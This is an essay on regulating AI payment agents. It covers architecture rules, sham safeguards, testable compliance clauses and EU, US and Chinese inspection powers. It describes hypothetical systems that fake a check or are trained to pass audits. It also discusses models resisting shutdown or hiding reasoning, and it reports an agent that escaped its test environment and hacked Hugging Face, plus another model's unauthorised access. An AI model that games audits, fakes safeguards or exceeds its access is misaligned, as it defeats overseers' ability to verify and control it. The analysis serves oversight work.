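| Simple, lender sets the weights | 1.79 | 6.20 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator sets the weights | 1.00 | 3.48 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, general explainer | 0.87 | 4.56 | 0.1025 |
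| Complex, targeted explainer | 0.04 | 3.98 | 0.1031 |

Without regulation, the lender approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often. The general explainer reduced this gap to 0.9 points, and the targeted one almost eliminated it. The paper's introduction says a very simple model reduces the gap by only 1.0 point, but in the results above, 1.0 point is the gap that remains when the regulator sets the weights. Simple models therefore narrowed the gap much more than the introduction suggests. Both kinds of audited model still predicted repayment more accurately than either simple model.

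The targeted explainer's success depends partly on the 85% cut-off. Average scores still differed by 4.0 points between the groups, slightly more than under the regulator's simple model. In a second exercise, the regulator cared about losses in a recession. Audited complex models again did better than simple ones, but the regulator's choice of explainer made little difference.

Much of the accuracy lost by using a simple model also came from limiting it to five variables. A weighted sum of all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, close to the 0.0934 of the boosted trees. No official could keep 518 weights in mind, but a computer could check them easily. A regulator with better tools might therefore get most of the accuracy while keeping a readable model.

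### From credit scores to AI agents

A credit score is an imperfect guide to an AI agent. The score is a single number calculated from a fixed list of variables, while an agent reads free text and takes many steps, so there is no obvious set of five variables to audit. Average squared error is a sensible measure when mistakes are frequent and mostly small, but the one invoice in a million that empties an account would barely change it. The model also leaves out the possibility that a system behaves differently during an audit.

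More importantly, the explainer uses only a model's scores. If two credit models gave each applicant the same score, they would get the same explanation, however different they were inside. Blattner and colleagues' audit is therefore a well-targeted behavioural test, and it couldn't distinguish system A from system B if they gave the same outputs. Their estimate of how much is lost by requiring simpler models also doesn't apply to system A's check, because the check doesn't make the model beside it any simpler.

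Their condition is still useful as an analogy. A regulator can describe what it wants in one line, such as "Pay only accounts on the approved list", but nobody can summarise all the ways a fraudster might talk a model out of following it. Because the model's possible departures from the ideal are harder to describe than the ideal itself, a simple component should decide which accounts can be paid. A simple rule would be bad at judging whether an invoice's wording is suspicious, because the ideal is itself hard to describe in that case.

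### When a rule applies and when someone checks it

After choosing a rule, a regulator still has to decide when to enforce it. Gillis and colleagues distinguish the stage that a rule governs from the stage at which someone checks compliance. A rule can govern what happens before training (such as which data a firm may use), the trained system before deployment, or the results of deployment. Someone can check compliance at that stage or any later one. For example, a regulator could ban firms from training on a type of data but investigate only if the deployed system discriminated.

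The paper illustrates the advantages with a lender who can choose a risky or a conservative lending policy. The lender always earns more from the risky policy, but the regulator wants it only when the economy is likely to do well. The lender's training data give some information about whether it is. Inspecting the lender's choice costs the regulator c.

| Regulation | Regulator's expected benefit | Lender's expected profit |
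|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 |
| Ban the risky policy in advance | 2 | 2.5 |
| Heavy penalty after a bad outcome | 2 | 2.5 |
| Inspect before deployment | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Inspect only after a bad outcome | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

The heavy penalty does no better than the ban because it deters the lender from risky lending even when the data support it. Inspection lets the regulator distinguish bad decisions from bad luck. Inspecting only after a bad outcome gives the same incentives as always inspecting, at a quarter of the expected cost, because risky lending ends badly only a quarter of the time.

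A rule requiring a payment check governs the finished system, and a regulator could enforce it by inspecting an agent's internals only after a suspicious payment. This would avoid many inspections, but it would work only if someone notices the payment, the provider has kept the version of the agent that made it, and society can tolerate the first loss.

Gillis and colleagues also show that if a regulator's summary of a lending policy can't distinguish risky lending from conservative lending, no rule based on that summary will help. Behavioural tests similarly fail to distinguish between systems A, B and C. An architecture rule needs an inspection that separates A from B and C.

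### Architecture rules that already exist

Engineers in other fields already restrict designs because they don't trust reliability figures on their own. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a refinery gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with stricter requirements at each level. Designers have to supply numerical evidence of reliability and also follow limits on how they arrange the hardware, known as architectural constraints. Lundteigen and Rausand write in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints* that the constraints are meant to stop people from using overoptimistic failure figures to justify designs that are too simple. Without them, exida's *Back to Basics 15 Architectural Constraints* says, someone could claim that a single set of equipment had reduced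 risk by a factor of ten million.

The main method, called Route 1H, depends on the safe failure fraction, which is roughly the share of a component's failures that leave the system in a safe state or that its diagnostics catch. The trade magazine PTQ (2024) gives the example of valves in a SIL 3 system. If the safe failure fraction is below 60%, the designer needs three valves in series, so that any one of them can stop the flow. At 60% or above, two are enough, but the designer can't drop the second valve by calculating that one is reliable enough alone.

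The same example shows how firms respond to such a rule. PTQ reports that designers and manufacturers have always tried to prove a fraction of at least 60%, because doing so saves them the cost of a valve. The constraint has shifted some of the pressure to produce a favourable number from one number to another.

Aviation has a closer parallel to the self-checking decision algorithm. In run-time assurance, a monitor watches a complex flight controller that engineers can't fully verify. If the aircraft approaches a safety limit, the monitor hands control to a simpler backup that engineers can verify. ASTM International's standard F3269 describes this arrangement for drones. The standard is voluntary, so it has the force of an architecture rule only where an aviation authority relies on it to approve aircraft.

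Payment agents can have a simpler backup than aircraft, because an agent can usually just not pay, while an aircraft has to keep flying. But the safety limit is harder to define for payment agents, because no instrument measures fraud the way an altimeter measures height.

Valves are also easier to reason about than models. A second valve helps because valves often fail independently. Microchip, a chipmaker, explains in its documentation that the chance of independent channels all failing together is the product of their separate chances, so if two channels each fail once in 1,000 times, both fail together once in a million. Two AI models with similar training may well accept the same fake invoice, in which case the second adds almost nothing. A rule that merely required two models would imitate IEC 61508 without ensuring the independence that makes a second valve useful.

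### The objection that such rules freeze technology

Coglianese and Crum object that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed technical rules. To write such a rule, a regulator has to know the right design in advance, and developers usually know more about this than regulators do. A badly chosen rule can also backfire. If a law banned models from using race, they could still learn to use postcodes to discriminate, and developers might find the discrimination harder to detect. In payments, a law that required companies to check payees against an approved list could keep them using lists long after someone had invented a better way to verify payees.

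One reply is that a rule can admit equivalent designs. IEC 61508 has done this since its 2010 edition, which O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508* summarises. Under Route 2H, a designer can ignore the safe failure fraction if the design has enough failure data from real use and still meets a minimum level of redundancy. The hypothetical payment rule is flexible from the start, since it requires an independent check but lets providers choose how to build it.

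This answers only part of the objection. The first edition of IEC 61508 dates from around 2000, so the alternative took about ten years to arrive, and AI companies now release new models every few months. Relying on field data also favours established firms, because a newcomer has none. Someone also has to decide what counts as equivalent. The provider of system B could claim that its training works as well as a check and offer a clean test record as proof. If the regulator accepted that, the architecture rule would turn back into a behavioural test. An equivalence clause should therefore allow new kinds of check but still require one.

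A specialist body could make these decisions faster than a legislature. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all developers of the most advanced AI. It also reports that critics expect the organisation either to be captured by industry or to stifle it with regulation. The risk of capture seems especially serious for equivalence decisions, because they are technical and attract little public attention.

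Coglianese and Crum do accept narrow technical rules where a risk and its remedy are both well understood, such as requiring a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks for help with self-harm. The payee lookup seems to be such a rule.

### When an architecture rule is the better choice

An architecture rule makes most sense when the harm is hard to undo or the provider couldn't pay for it, since otherwise liability can achieve much of the same result with less inspection. Tests should also be unable to rule out the failures, either because they are too rare or because attackers have strong reasons to seek them out. Even when both conditions hold, the regulator should first check whether someone outside the system could block the harmful action, and should require a safeguard inside only if nobody outside has the information needed to do so.

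It also helps if the required behaviour is much easier to describe than the ways of departing from it, as with the approved list. Inspectors need an affordable way to tell a working safeguard from a fake one. Otherwise the rule mostly hurts honest providers, who pay for a real check and then compete with system C.

For the payment agents, these conditions point to different rules for different problems. A limit on failures can deal with honest mistakes, and banks can block payments to unapproved accounts. But if an approved supplier bills a company twice for one delivery, using different invoice numbers, only someone with the company's own records could spot it, so the regulator has a good reason to require a check inside the agent.

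## Writing the rule so that compliance can be checked

Suppose a regulator wants payment agents to catch suppliers who bill twice for one delivery. If the law required only that "the system must check itself", every provider could claim to comply. System B's provider could argue that its model checks each invoice while reading it, and system C's provider could point to the component labelled "payment check". The regulator needs requirements that an inspector can test and that a system with only a sham check would fail.

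### From an aim to testable requirements

In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) rewrites each requirement as a list of who acts, what they do, what the action affects, what condition must hold, what decision follows, what evidence the decision leaves, and who is accountable for it. For a rule that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders, the agent's action is creating an order, the condition is that the vendor is on the approved list, and the evidence is a signed record of the lookup, the decision and the order.

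System C could produce the same record, because its component could look up the vendor, log the lookup and approve the order anyway. Koch accepts that proving a guardrail ran does not prove safety. The list also does not cover who can switch the check off, whether the model can tamper with it, or how often it may be wrong, all of which a rule for payment agents would have to settle.

| Question | Possible requirement | Evidence |
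|---|---|---|
| Where does the check sit? | Between the model and every payment service | Settings showing that only the check holds the bank credentials |
| Which actions does it cover? | Every payment, whatever its size | A comparison of the bank's payments with the check's log |
| What information does it receive? | The order and the customer's records, but no text from the invoice | The code that passes data to the check |
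| Is it independent? | The model cannot change the check or the records it reads | Failed attempts to change them with the agent's own credentials |
| Can it block an action? | No money leaves after a rejection, or while the check is down | Forbidden orders sent straight to the check, and a trial with the check offline |
| Who can switch it off? | Only a named employee of the customer | Access permissions and a log of every suspension |
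| How often may it be wrong? | It approves at most 1 in 10,000 forbidden orders and rejects at most 1 in 100 proper ones | Results on orders that the inspector chooses |

Comparing the check's approvals with the bank's payments is probably the easiest of these tests to run. If the bank made 4,812 payments and the check approved 4,790, 22 payments were made without its approval.

The error rate needs two numbers, the share of bad payments the check lets through and the share of good payments it rejects. A check that rejected every payment would let no bad ones through, but the customer would soon switch it off.

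It is easy to base a compliance check on the wrong information. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) describes a credit agent in real use whose rules forbid it to set a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. A program can't enforce this rule by reading the field, because the agent writes the field and its value shows only what the agent claimed. A check on payments likewise has to use records that the agent can't edit.

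### Present or working

A structural definition requires a certain component to be present and connected in a certain way, while a functional definition requires that removing the component would change certain decisions. System C meets the structural definition because it has a component in the right place that receives every payment. It fails the functional definition because that component approves every payment, so removing it would not change any decisions.

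The functional test can also give the wrong result for a compliant system. System A's model may reject all the bad invoices in a test suite, leaving its check nothing to block. Removing the check would then change nothing, and A would look just like C. An inspector can avoid this by sending payment orders directly to whatever comes after the model.

The check uses the customer's records to approve or reject each payment order. Without it, the system would pay every order, so removing the check changes the result for exactly the orders it rejects. A working check rejects nearly all forbidden orders and approves nearly all proper ones, while system C's check approves every order.

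This test requires more from the provider, who has to give the inspector a way to insert orders. But an order has only a few fields, so nobody needs to forge realistic invoices. As before, showing an error rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without an error. Rhodes estimates that a coded check takes microseconds to run and a language model takes seconds to answer. The whole test would finish almost immediately for a coded check and take about a day for a model that needed three seconds per order.

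A functional definition also leaves room for new designs. For example, a company's warehouse could issue a single-use digital token for each delivery, and the bank could pay only against a token. A second bill for the same delivery would go unpaid because no token was left, even though no component had reviewed the bill. A law requiring "a component that reviews each payment" would ban this design, which may well be better than system A's.

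A functional test is poor at finding other routes to the money. The inspector could insert thousands of orders at one point and never learn that the agent also has a company card. So it seems best to define the routes structurally, by who holds which credentials, and the safeguard's decisions functionally.

### A model clause

A short clause for the double-billing problem might read as follows.

1. A provider may deploy a payment agent only if a safeguard can block every payment order from the agent before any payment service acts on it.
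2. The safeguard must block an order unless it names a delivery that the customer has recorded as received, the payee is the supplier of that delivery, no earlier payment names the same delivery, and the amount is no more than the agreed price.
3. The agent must have no means of changing the safeguard, the records it relies on, or its settings. Only an employee whom the customer names may suspend the safeguard, and the agent may not pay while it is suspended.
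4. When an inspector submits orders in place of the model's, the safeguard must block at least 9,999 in 10,000 of the orders that paragraph 2 forbids and allow at least 99 in 100 of the others.
5. The provider must log every decision, and must repeat the test in paragraph 4 before deploying any change to the safeguard.

System C fails the test in paragraph 4 because it approves the inspector's forbidden orders. System B fails too, because nothing checks orders between its model and the bank. B's provider might object that the inspector bypasses the model, which does the checking in B. The inspector does this because the test is meant to show what happens when the model makes a mistake.

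System A passes only if its check matches payments by delivery. If the check looks for repeated invoice numbers instead, a supplier can get paid twice for the same delivery by changing the number, so A fails. That seems right, since the regulator wrote the rule for this case.

The clause has a gap, because the model chooses which delivery an order names. If a supplier bills twice for one delivery, the model could mistakenly charge the second bill to another, unpaid delivery from the same supplier. The safeguard would approve this, but would block the payment when the supplier later billed for that other delivery. The supplier could receive money too early, but never more than the agreed price of everything it had delivered.

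The clause also doesn't work for rent, legal advice or anything else that isn't delivered to a warehouse. For these, someone would have to record that the company had received what it was paying for, and the clause would be only as reliable as that record.

### Which requirements a fixed procedure can settle

Code can apply paragraph 2 because it only has to compare entries in records. Many legal requirements involve more than that. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) suggests four questions for deciding whether a requirement belongs in a check that runs before each action. Can the system observe the event in time? Is the rule clear enough to automate? Can anyone intervene early enough to help, without defeating the task? Could someone later reconstruct what happened from the evidence? A requirement suits such a check if the first three answers are yes, and an audit if only the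 last is.

The double-billing rule does well on all four criteria. A requirement that an agent rank suppliers fairly fails on clarity, and Koch would leave it to audits and human review. This seems sensible, but someone has to sort the rules, and a company may face thousands of them. Letting a language model do the sorting would be convenient.

Rhodes tested whether language models can tell which conditions in a rule a fixed procedure could settle and which need judgment. For example, a firm might have to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can count the days, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgment. The study broke rules into 832 single conditions, and four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B) labelled each one. The conditions came from six collections, including the EU AI Act, guidance from the US financial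 regulator FINRA, and the rules of the credit agent. With variations in the instructions and wording, the study produced about 22,000 labels.

On easy cases, agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.92 to 0.99, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. It fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on the AI Act and FINRA conditions. GPT-4o classified 41 of those 231 conditions as ones a fixed procedure could settle, while Llama classified 145 that way. The models were not unanimous on 65% of the AI Act conditions, 52% of FINRA's and 33% of the credit agent's.

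The credit agent's rules produced less disagreement but a more dangerous kind of error. All four models too often classified conditions that needed judgment as ones a fixed procedure could settle. GPT-4o, the most cautious model on the regulatory text, misclassified 71% of the agent conditions that needed judgment. When all four models agreed that a fixed procedure could settle a condition, they were right 97% of the time on the regulatory text but 83% of the time on the agent's rules, where 7 of the 41 conditions they agreed on needed judgment. A company that relied on their agreement would have automated those seven without sending them to a person.

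Clearer instructions reduced disagreement between the models but didn't make their answers reliable. With a detailed procedure and worked examples, the share of disputed AI Act conditions fell from 65% to 34%. On the 71 regulatory conditions where the models newly agreed, however, they were right only 57.7% of the time, while answering "fixed procedure" every time would have scored 74.6%.

Rhodes also wrote the check that each condition implied and tested it. To pass, a check had to read only fields that the agent couldn't write, respond when those fields changed, and give the same answer when someone reworded the record. This test accepted 20 of the agent's conditions and was right about 17 of them (85%). That is hardly better than the models' unanimous vote, and it covers half as many conditions. A check can also pass while enforcing only part of a rule. One obligation had three parts,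 and its check covered only one of them.

These numbers deserve limited weight because the four models are old, a language model supplied the "correct" labels for the regulatory text, and only 24 of the agent's 73 conditions needed judgment. A newer kind of model that reasons before answering did even worse on the agent's rules, but it was small. When a person labelled 53 FINRA rules instead, the models still disagreed about as much, though all of them now erred on the side of caution. For a rule as short as the payment clause, it takes little effort for people to decide which conditions code can settle and then try to make the code fail, and they should do so.

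### Existing laws and proposals

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. A company's payment agent is probably not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The overseer must, for example, be able to override the system's output and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. An inspector can test the button, but it is much harder to check whether the oversight is effective, because people may end up rubber-stamping whatever the AI suggests, as Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. Article 14 is more exact about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. An inspector can count the confirmations but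 can't easily tell whether the second person checked the match.

Annex IV of the Act requires technical documents that describe a system's architecture, including how its software components feed into each other. An inspector can compare this description with the code. But the Act doesn't require the architecture to include an independent check, so system B's provider could truthfully document a system without one. System C's diagram would also be accurate but incomplete.

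Holtman proposes prescribing architectures, some of which are easy to check. An inspector could read the hand-written rules in an advertising system's compliance module and test it with illegal advertisements. Holtman also worries that a system trained to maximise profit would treat fines as a price, and mistreat only the customers who were unlikely to complain. One remedy is to leave fines out of the profit figure that the system learns to maximise, and another is to multiply them by 100. An inspector could check for either in the training code, but would learn only what training rewarded, not what the system learned. Holtman's third remedy, editing the regulator out of the system's learned model of the world, was still an open research problem for deep learning in 2021, so a regulator could hardly confirm that a provider had done it.

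*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes regulating a measurement taken inside the model. It divides agency into preference rigidity (keeping the same preferences across tasks), independent operation (proceeding without human oversight) and goal persistence (pursuing a goal despite obstacles). A probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity) would score each one, and a controller would adjust that activity until the score reached a target between −1 and 1. Regulators could set limits for particular industries and a ceiling for everyone, and insurers could charge more for higher scores.

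An inspector with the model's weights and an agreed probe could calculate the score and check it against a numerical limit. Boddy and Joseph ran no experiments and say the approach still needs validation, so it is not known whether the score measures agency. A regulator would have to choose the calibration tasks that set the scale, because providers could otherwise pick tasks that lowered their scores. The probes also measure only the model. If ordinary code restarted the model after every failure, the agent would be persistent even if the model's score were low.

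Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a draft code for the company's own models, not a law. It runs to 37 pages, and Microsoft intends it to guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*).

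Testers could check whether a model resists shutdown by ordering it to stop in the middle of tasks, but a model that complies in tests may not comply elsewhere. A regulator could check more if the rule instead required a stop control that cuts off the model's computing power and credentials and that the model cannot reach. An inspector could then confirm that shutdown works without predicting how the model would react to it.

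A ban on hidden reasoning is harder to check. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a regulator could require providers to keep this text in full and in ordinary language. It could also require that a model pass only text from one step of its reasoning to the next, which an inspector could verify in the code. But Reed and colleagues note that a model's account of its reasoning need not be true. An inspector could change a sentence of the reasoning and see whether the action changed. If it didn't, the text probably didn't lead to the action, but even if it did, reasoning that the model didn't write down might also have affected the action.

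### Changes after the inspection

Providers update their models often, so a rule has to specify which changes require a new test. When Rhodes repeated the study's labelling months later, the three unchanged models gave the same labels 97.2% to 99.4% of the time, but the fourth, which its provider had upgraded, did not reproduce its earlier labels. If a payment check is itself a language model, an upgrade should therefore trigger a new test. If the check is ordinary code, the provider can replace the planning model without repeating the test in paragraph 4, which never involved that model. The provider only has to make sure that the new model gets no extra access.

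The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or the system's purpose. A provider therefore has to judge whether a change affects compliance before it knows whether it needs a new assessment. The payment clause avoids this problem by covering every change to the safeguard, which is practical only because the test costs little to run.

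Customers also change systems. A company might connect its agent to a second bank account, or let it use a browser where an employee is already logged in to the bank. The agent might also enlist another agent that has its own means of paying. The safeguard would still work on every order it received, but payments could bypass it.

It isn't obvious who should be responsible for this. Microsoft's terms for its AI services make customers responsible for technical and operational measures in the applications they build, including autonomous ones. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, argue that responsibility should follow each party's contribution, knowledge and control. They point out that developers don't know how customers will use a model, while the firms that adapt it are often smaller and less technically capable. For payments, the provider could be responsible for every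 route it supplies and for warning customers about the rest, and a customer that adds a route would have to send it through the safeguard. The comparison with bank records would show whether the customer had done so, if the inspector knew about all the accounts.

Training can cause a subtler change. Suppose system A's provider trains the model on the check's rejections, and the model learns to stop proposing payments that the check would reject. The agent improves, but the check now rejects almost nothing, and its log looks like system C's. The provider may decide that the check is redundant and remove it to save money, or may leave it running and not notice when a software update breaks it.

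Under the payment clause, removing the check would be a breach even if the agent's behaviour stayed the same, because the model would then both propose and judge payments, and nothing else would stop a payment if an invoice fooled the model. The regulator shouldn't treat an empty rejection log as evidence that the check works or that it doesn't. Sending the check a few forbidden orders every week would show whether it still works.

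## Obtaining legal access to the inside of the system

An inspector can send forbidden orders directly to system A's check only if the provider gives them access to its internals. A provider with a sham check has a strong reason to refuse, so enforcing an architecture rule depends on what access the law lets a regulator demand.

A regulator may have the legal power to see documents, examine the system itself, or stop its deployment, and it can have any of these powers without the others. A regulator that could only see documents would read system C's accurate diagram and find nothing wrong. If it could also examine the system, it would discover the sham check but might be unable to take C off the market. A regulator that could only stop deployment would have to guess which agents to stop. As of December 2026, the EU has all three powers over some kinds of AI, while the UK and the US rely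 mostly on documents and on what companies agree to show.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has its strongest powers under the EU AI Act over general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into products such as payment agents. The Commission enforces the rules through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers, all available since 2 August 2026.

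Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand documents from a provider, including technical documentation, summaries of the training data and reports on the model. A provider that refuses or misleads the office risks a fine.

Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office can examine the model itself if the documents were not enough to settle whether the provider complies with the Act, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, which is roughly a large-scale danger from one of the most capable models. The office must first consult a board of member states. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards before asking for access.

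Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The text requires an earlier evaluation only for a request to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission could therefore apparently request a withdrawal without having examined the model, as long as the withdrawal is necessary and appropriate.

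A provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding. This is probably the closest the Act comes to an architecture rule for such models. If a provider offered to put an independent check between its model and a dangerous action, the Commission could hold the provider to that design.

Otherwise, the three articles let the Commission enforce the Act's existing obligations, none of which requires a self-checking decision algorithm. The powers also apply to the model, not to everything other firms build around it, such as a payment check that a start-up adds to another company's model.

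### What Regulation 2026/1755 adds

Article 92 mentions source code but not weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, fills in the detail. The Commission may request:

- access through the interfaces that let software send inputs to the model
- "internal access", which the regulation leaves undefined but which presumably covers the versions and tools that staff use
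- the source code and the weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction.

The list is open-ended, and access can extend to everything the provider's own employees have. Access that broad includes white-box access and much of outside-the-box access.

With the power to modify the system's state, an examiner could disable a component while the model is working and see what changes. It is less clear whether the power covers retraining the model, for example to find out how easily its refusals disappear. The regulation does not define "system state", and a provider could argue that the term excludes permanent changes to the weights. The Commission could reply that the provider's employees routinely retrain the model.

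The Commission can only require access that suits the purpose of the evaluation, and its decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. The provider must remove any constraint that would seriously impede the evaluation. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed, so that a provider cannot technically comply by offering a link too slow to use.

The Commission may tell a provider to switch off logging that would record what the examiners do. Without this power, a provider could learn which tests the examiners run and train its next model to pass them, much as system B's provider did. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes an earlier draft that would have let the Commission order logging measures removed as well as disabled. The draft also gave providers at least 14 days to answer preliminary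 findings, and the final text raised this to 21.

The regulation also strengthens the power to stop deployment. In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage, such as to health or safety, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient before anyone has fully contested it. The Commission therefore couldn't use this power against a model merely because it lacked a safeguard that no law required.

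### Experts and secrets

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement, or directly from the scientific panel that advises it on AI. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with one during at least the previous 12 months.

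Such a contract counts against an expert but does not automatically disqualify them. A strict ban might leave few candidates, since many organisations that know how to test advanced models learned by working with their developers. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria.

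A shortage of people may constrain regulators more than their legal powers do. In May 2026, Christoph described the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

Experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must assess their information security before appointing them. In proceedings that could end in a fine, the provider can see the documents the Commission relies on, with secrets blacked out. Only named outside lawyers and experts can read the full file, and the Commission can require them to read it on its premises. In exceptional cases, it can withhold a document even from them.

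These file rules would stop one AI company from using a case against it to read a competitor's secrets. The Commission settles separately, in the conditions of each access decision, where its examiners may look at a provider's weights, so it could agree to work at the provider's offices.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. The requests went to more than thirty companies. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models and others copyright and transparency.

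That summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson told journalists that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

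Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that by 9 October the Commission was demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. The companies had already volunteered some documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

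The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and could open formal probes that month.

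The publicly reported steps are all requests for information. Four months is not long, and the Act encourages the AI Office to try documents first. But the Commission has not publicly used its power to examine weights, and providers may challenge that power in court when it first does. Uuk also describes a November open letter whose signatories urged the EU to move on to evaluations and build the capacity to verify providers' claims. They pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves.

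The Commission may also face a dispute over whether the Act covers these incidents. Lawyers disagree about that, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One difficulty is that the OpenAI agent was still in testing, and the Act excludes some testing done before a system goes on the market.

### High-risk systems after the Digital Omnibus

A separate power covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*, national authorities get full access to a provider's documentation and to the data it used for training and testing. They can see source code only if they give reasons and meet two conditions:

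1. They need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
2. They have exhausted tests, audits and checks of the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

An authority shouldn't have to keep testing indefinitely to satisfy the condition about insufficient evidence, since systems A and C can have the same test results and diagrams. But if the safeguard consists of trained tendencies in a model's weights, source code will not be enough, and Article 74 doesn't mention weights.

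The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu), left these conditions unchanged but postponed the requirements they depend on. Those requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, an authority can hardly claim to need source code to check compliance with them. Most systems already on the market when the requirements start will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly.

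National enforcement also started slowly. 高 notes that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office more power over systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office can order the provider to give access to such a system, explain how it works and keep documents, and it can carry out inspections remotely or on site. Its officials can enter business premises only within the EU, but an American company may keep its engineers and servers elsewhere. It is also unclear whether "access" to a system includes source code when the two conditions in Article 74 are not met. The Commission was still consulting on procedures for these cases in November, when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing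 Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supported the proposed safeguards.

A regulator's access to a payment agent would therefore depend on whether the same company built the agent and its underlying model. If one company built both, the AI Office could order access to the agent, arguably including its payment check. If a start-up built the agent on another company's model, a national authority would be responsible and could get the source code only if the agent counted as high-risk, which it probably wouldn't. Neither authority could ban the agent merely for lacking a check that the Act doesn't require.

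### California, New York and the US government

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish a report before they release a new model to others. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims.

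California's SB 53 does more to build trust than to enable verification. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the state receives confidential summaries of some risk assessments but not the underlying data, and has no independent technical means of checking them. Ziosi likewise expects that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Under SB 53, an official could read that a model has a safeguard but couldn't demand the weights to check whether it does.

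New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has nearly identical provisions. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state before they develop, deploy or operate an advanced model there, and to renew it every two years. From these filings the state learns which companies to watch, but little about what their models contain. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to Ziosi.

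At the federal level, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models under voluntary agreements with companies. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in September 2025, would require developers to give the Department of Energy code, training data and weights on request, and would bar them from releasing a model unless they complied. The bill would combine the power to examine a model with the power to stop its deployment, which no US law described here does.

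### China and the UK

China's algorithm filing system began in 2022 with rules on recommendation algorithms. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must file basic information about the algorithm and a report assessing its security. Interim measures from 2023 extended filing to generative AI. They also require providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and to give technical help, and officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The filing is mostly documents from the provider. An inspector could ask for more, but unlike the EU's rules, the measures don't list in detail what access to weights and infrastructure a provider must give.

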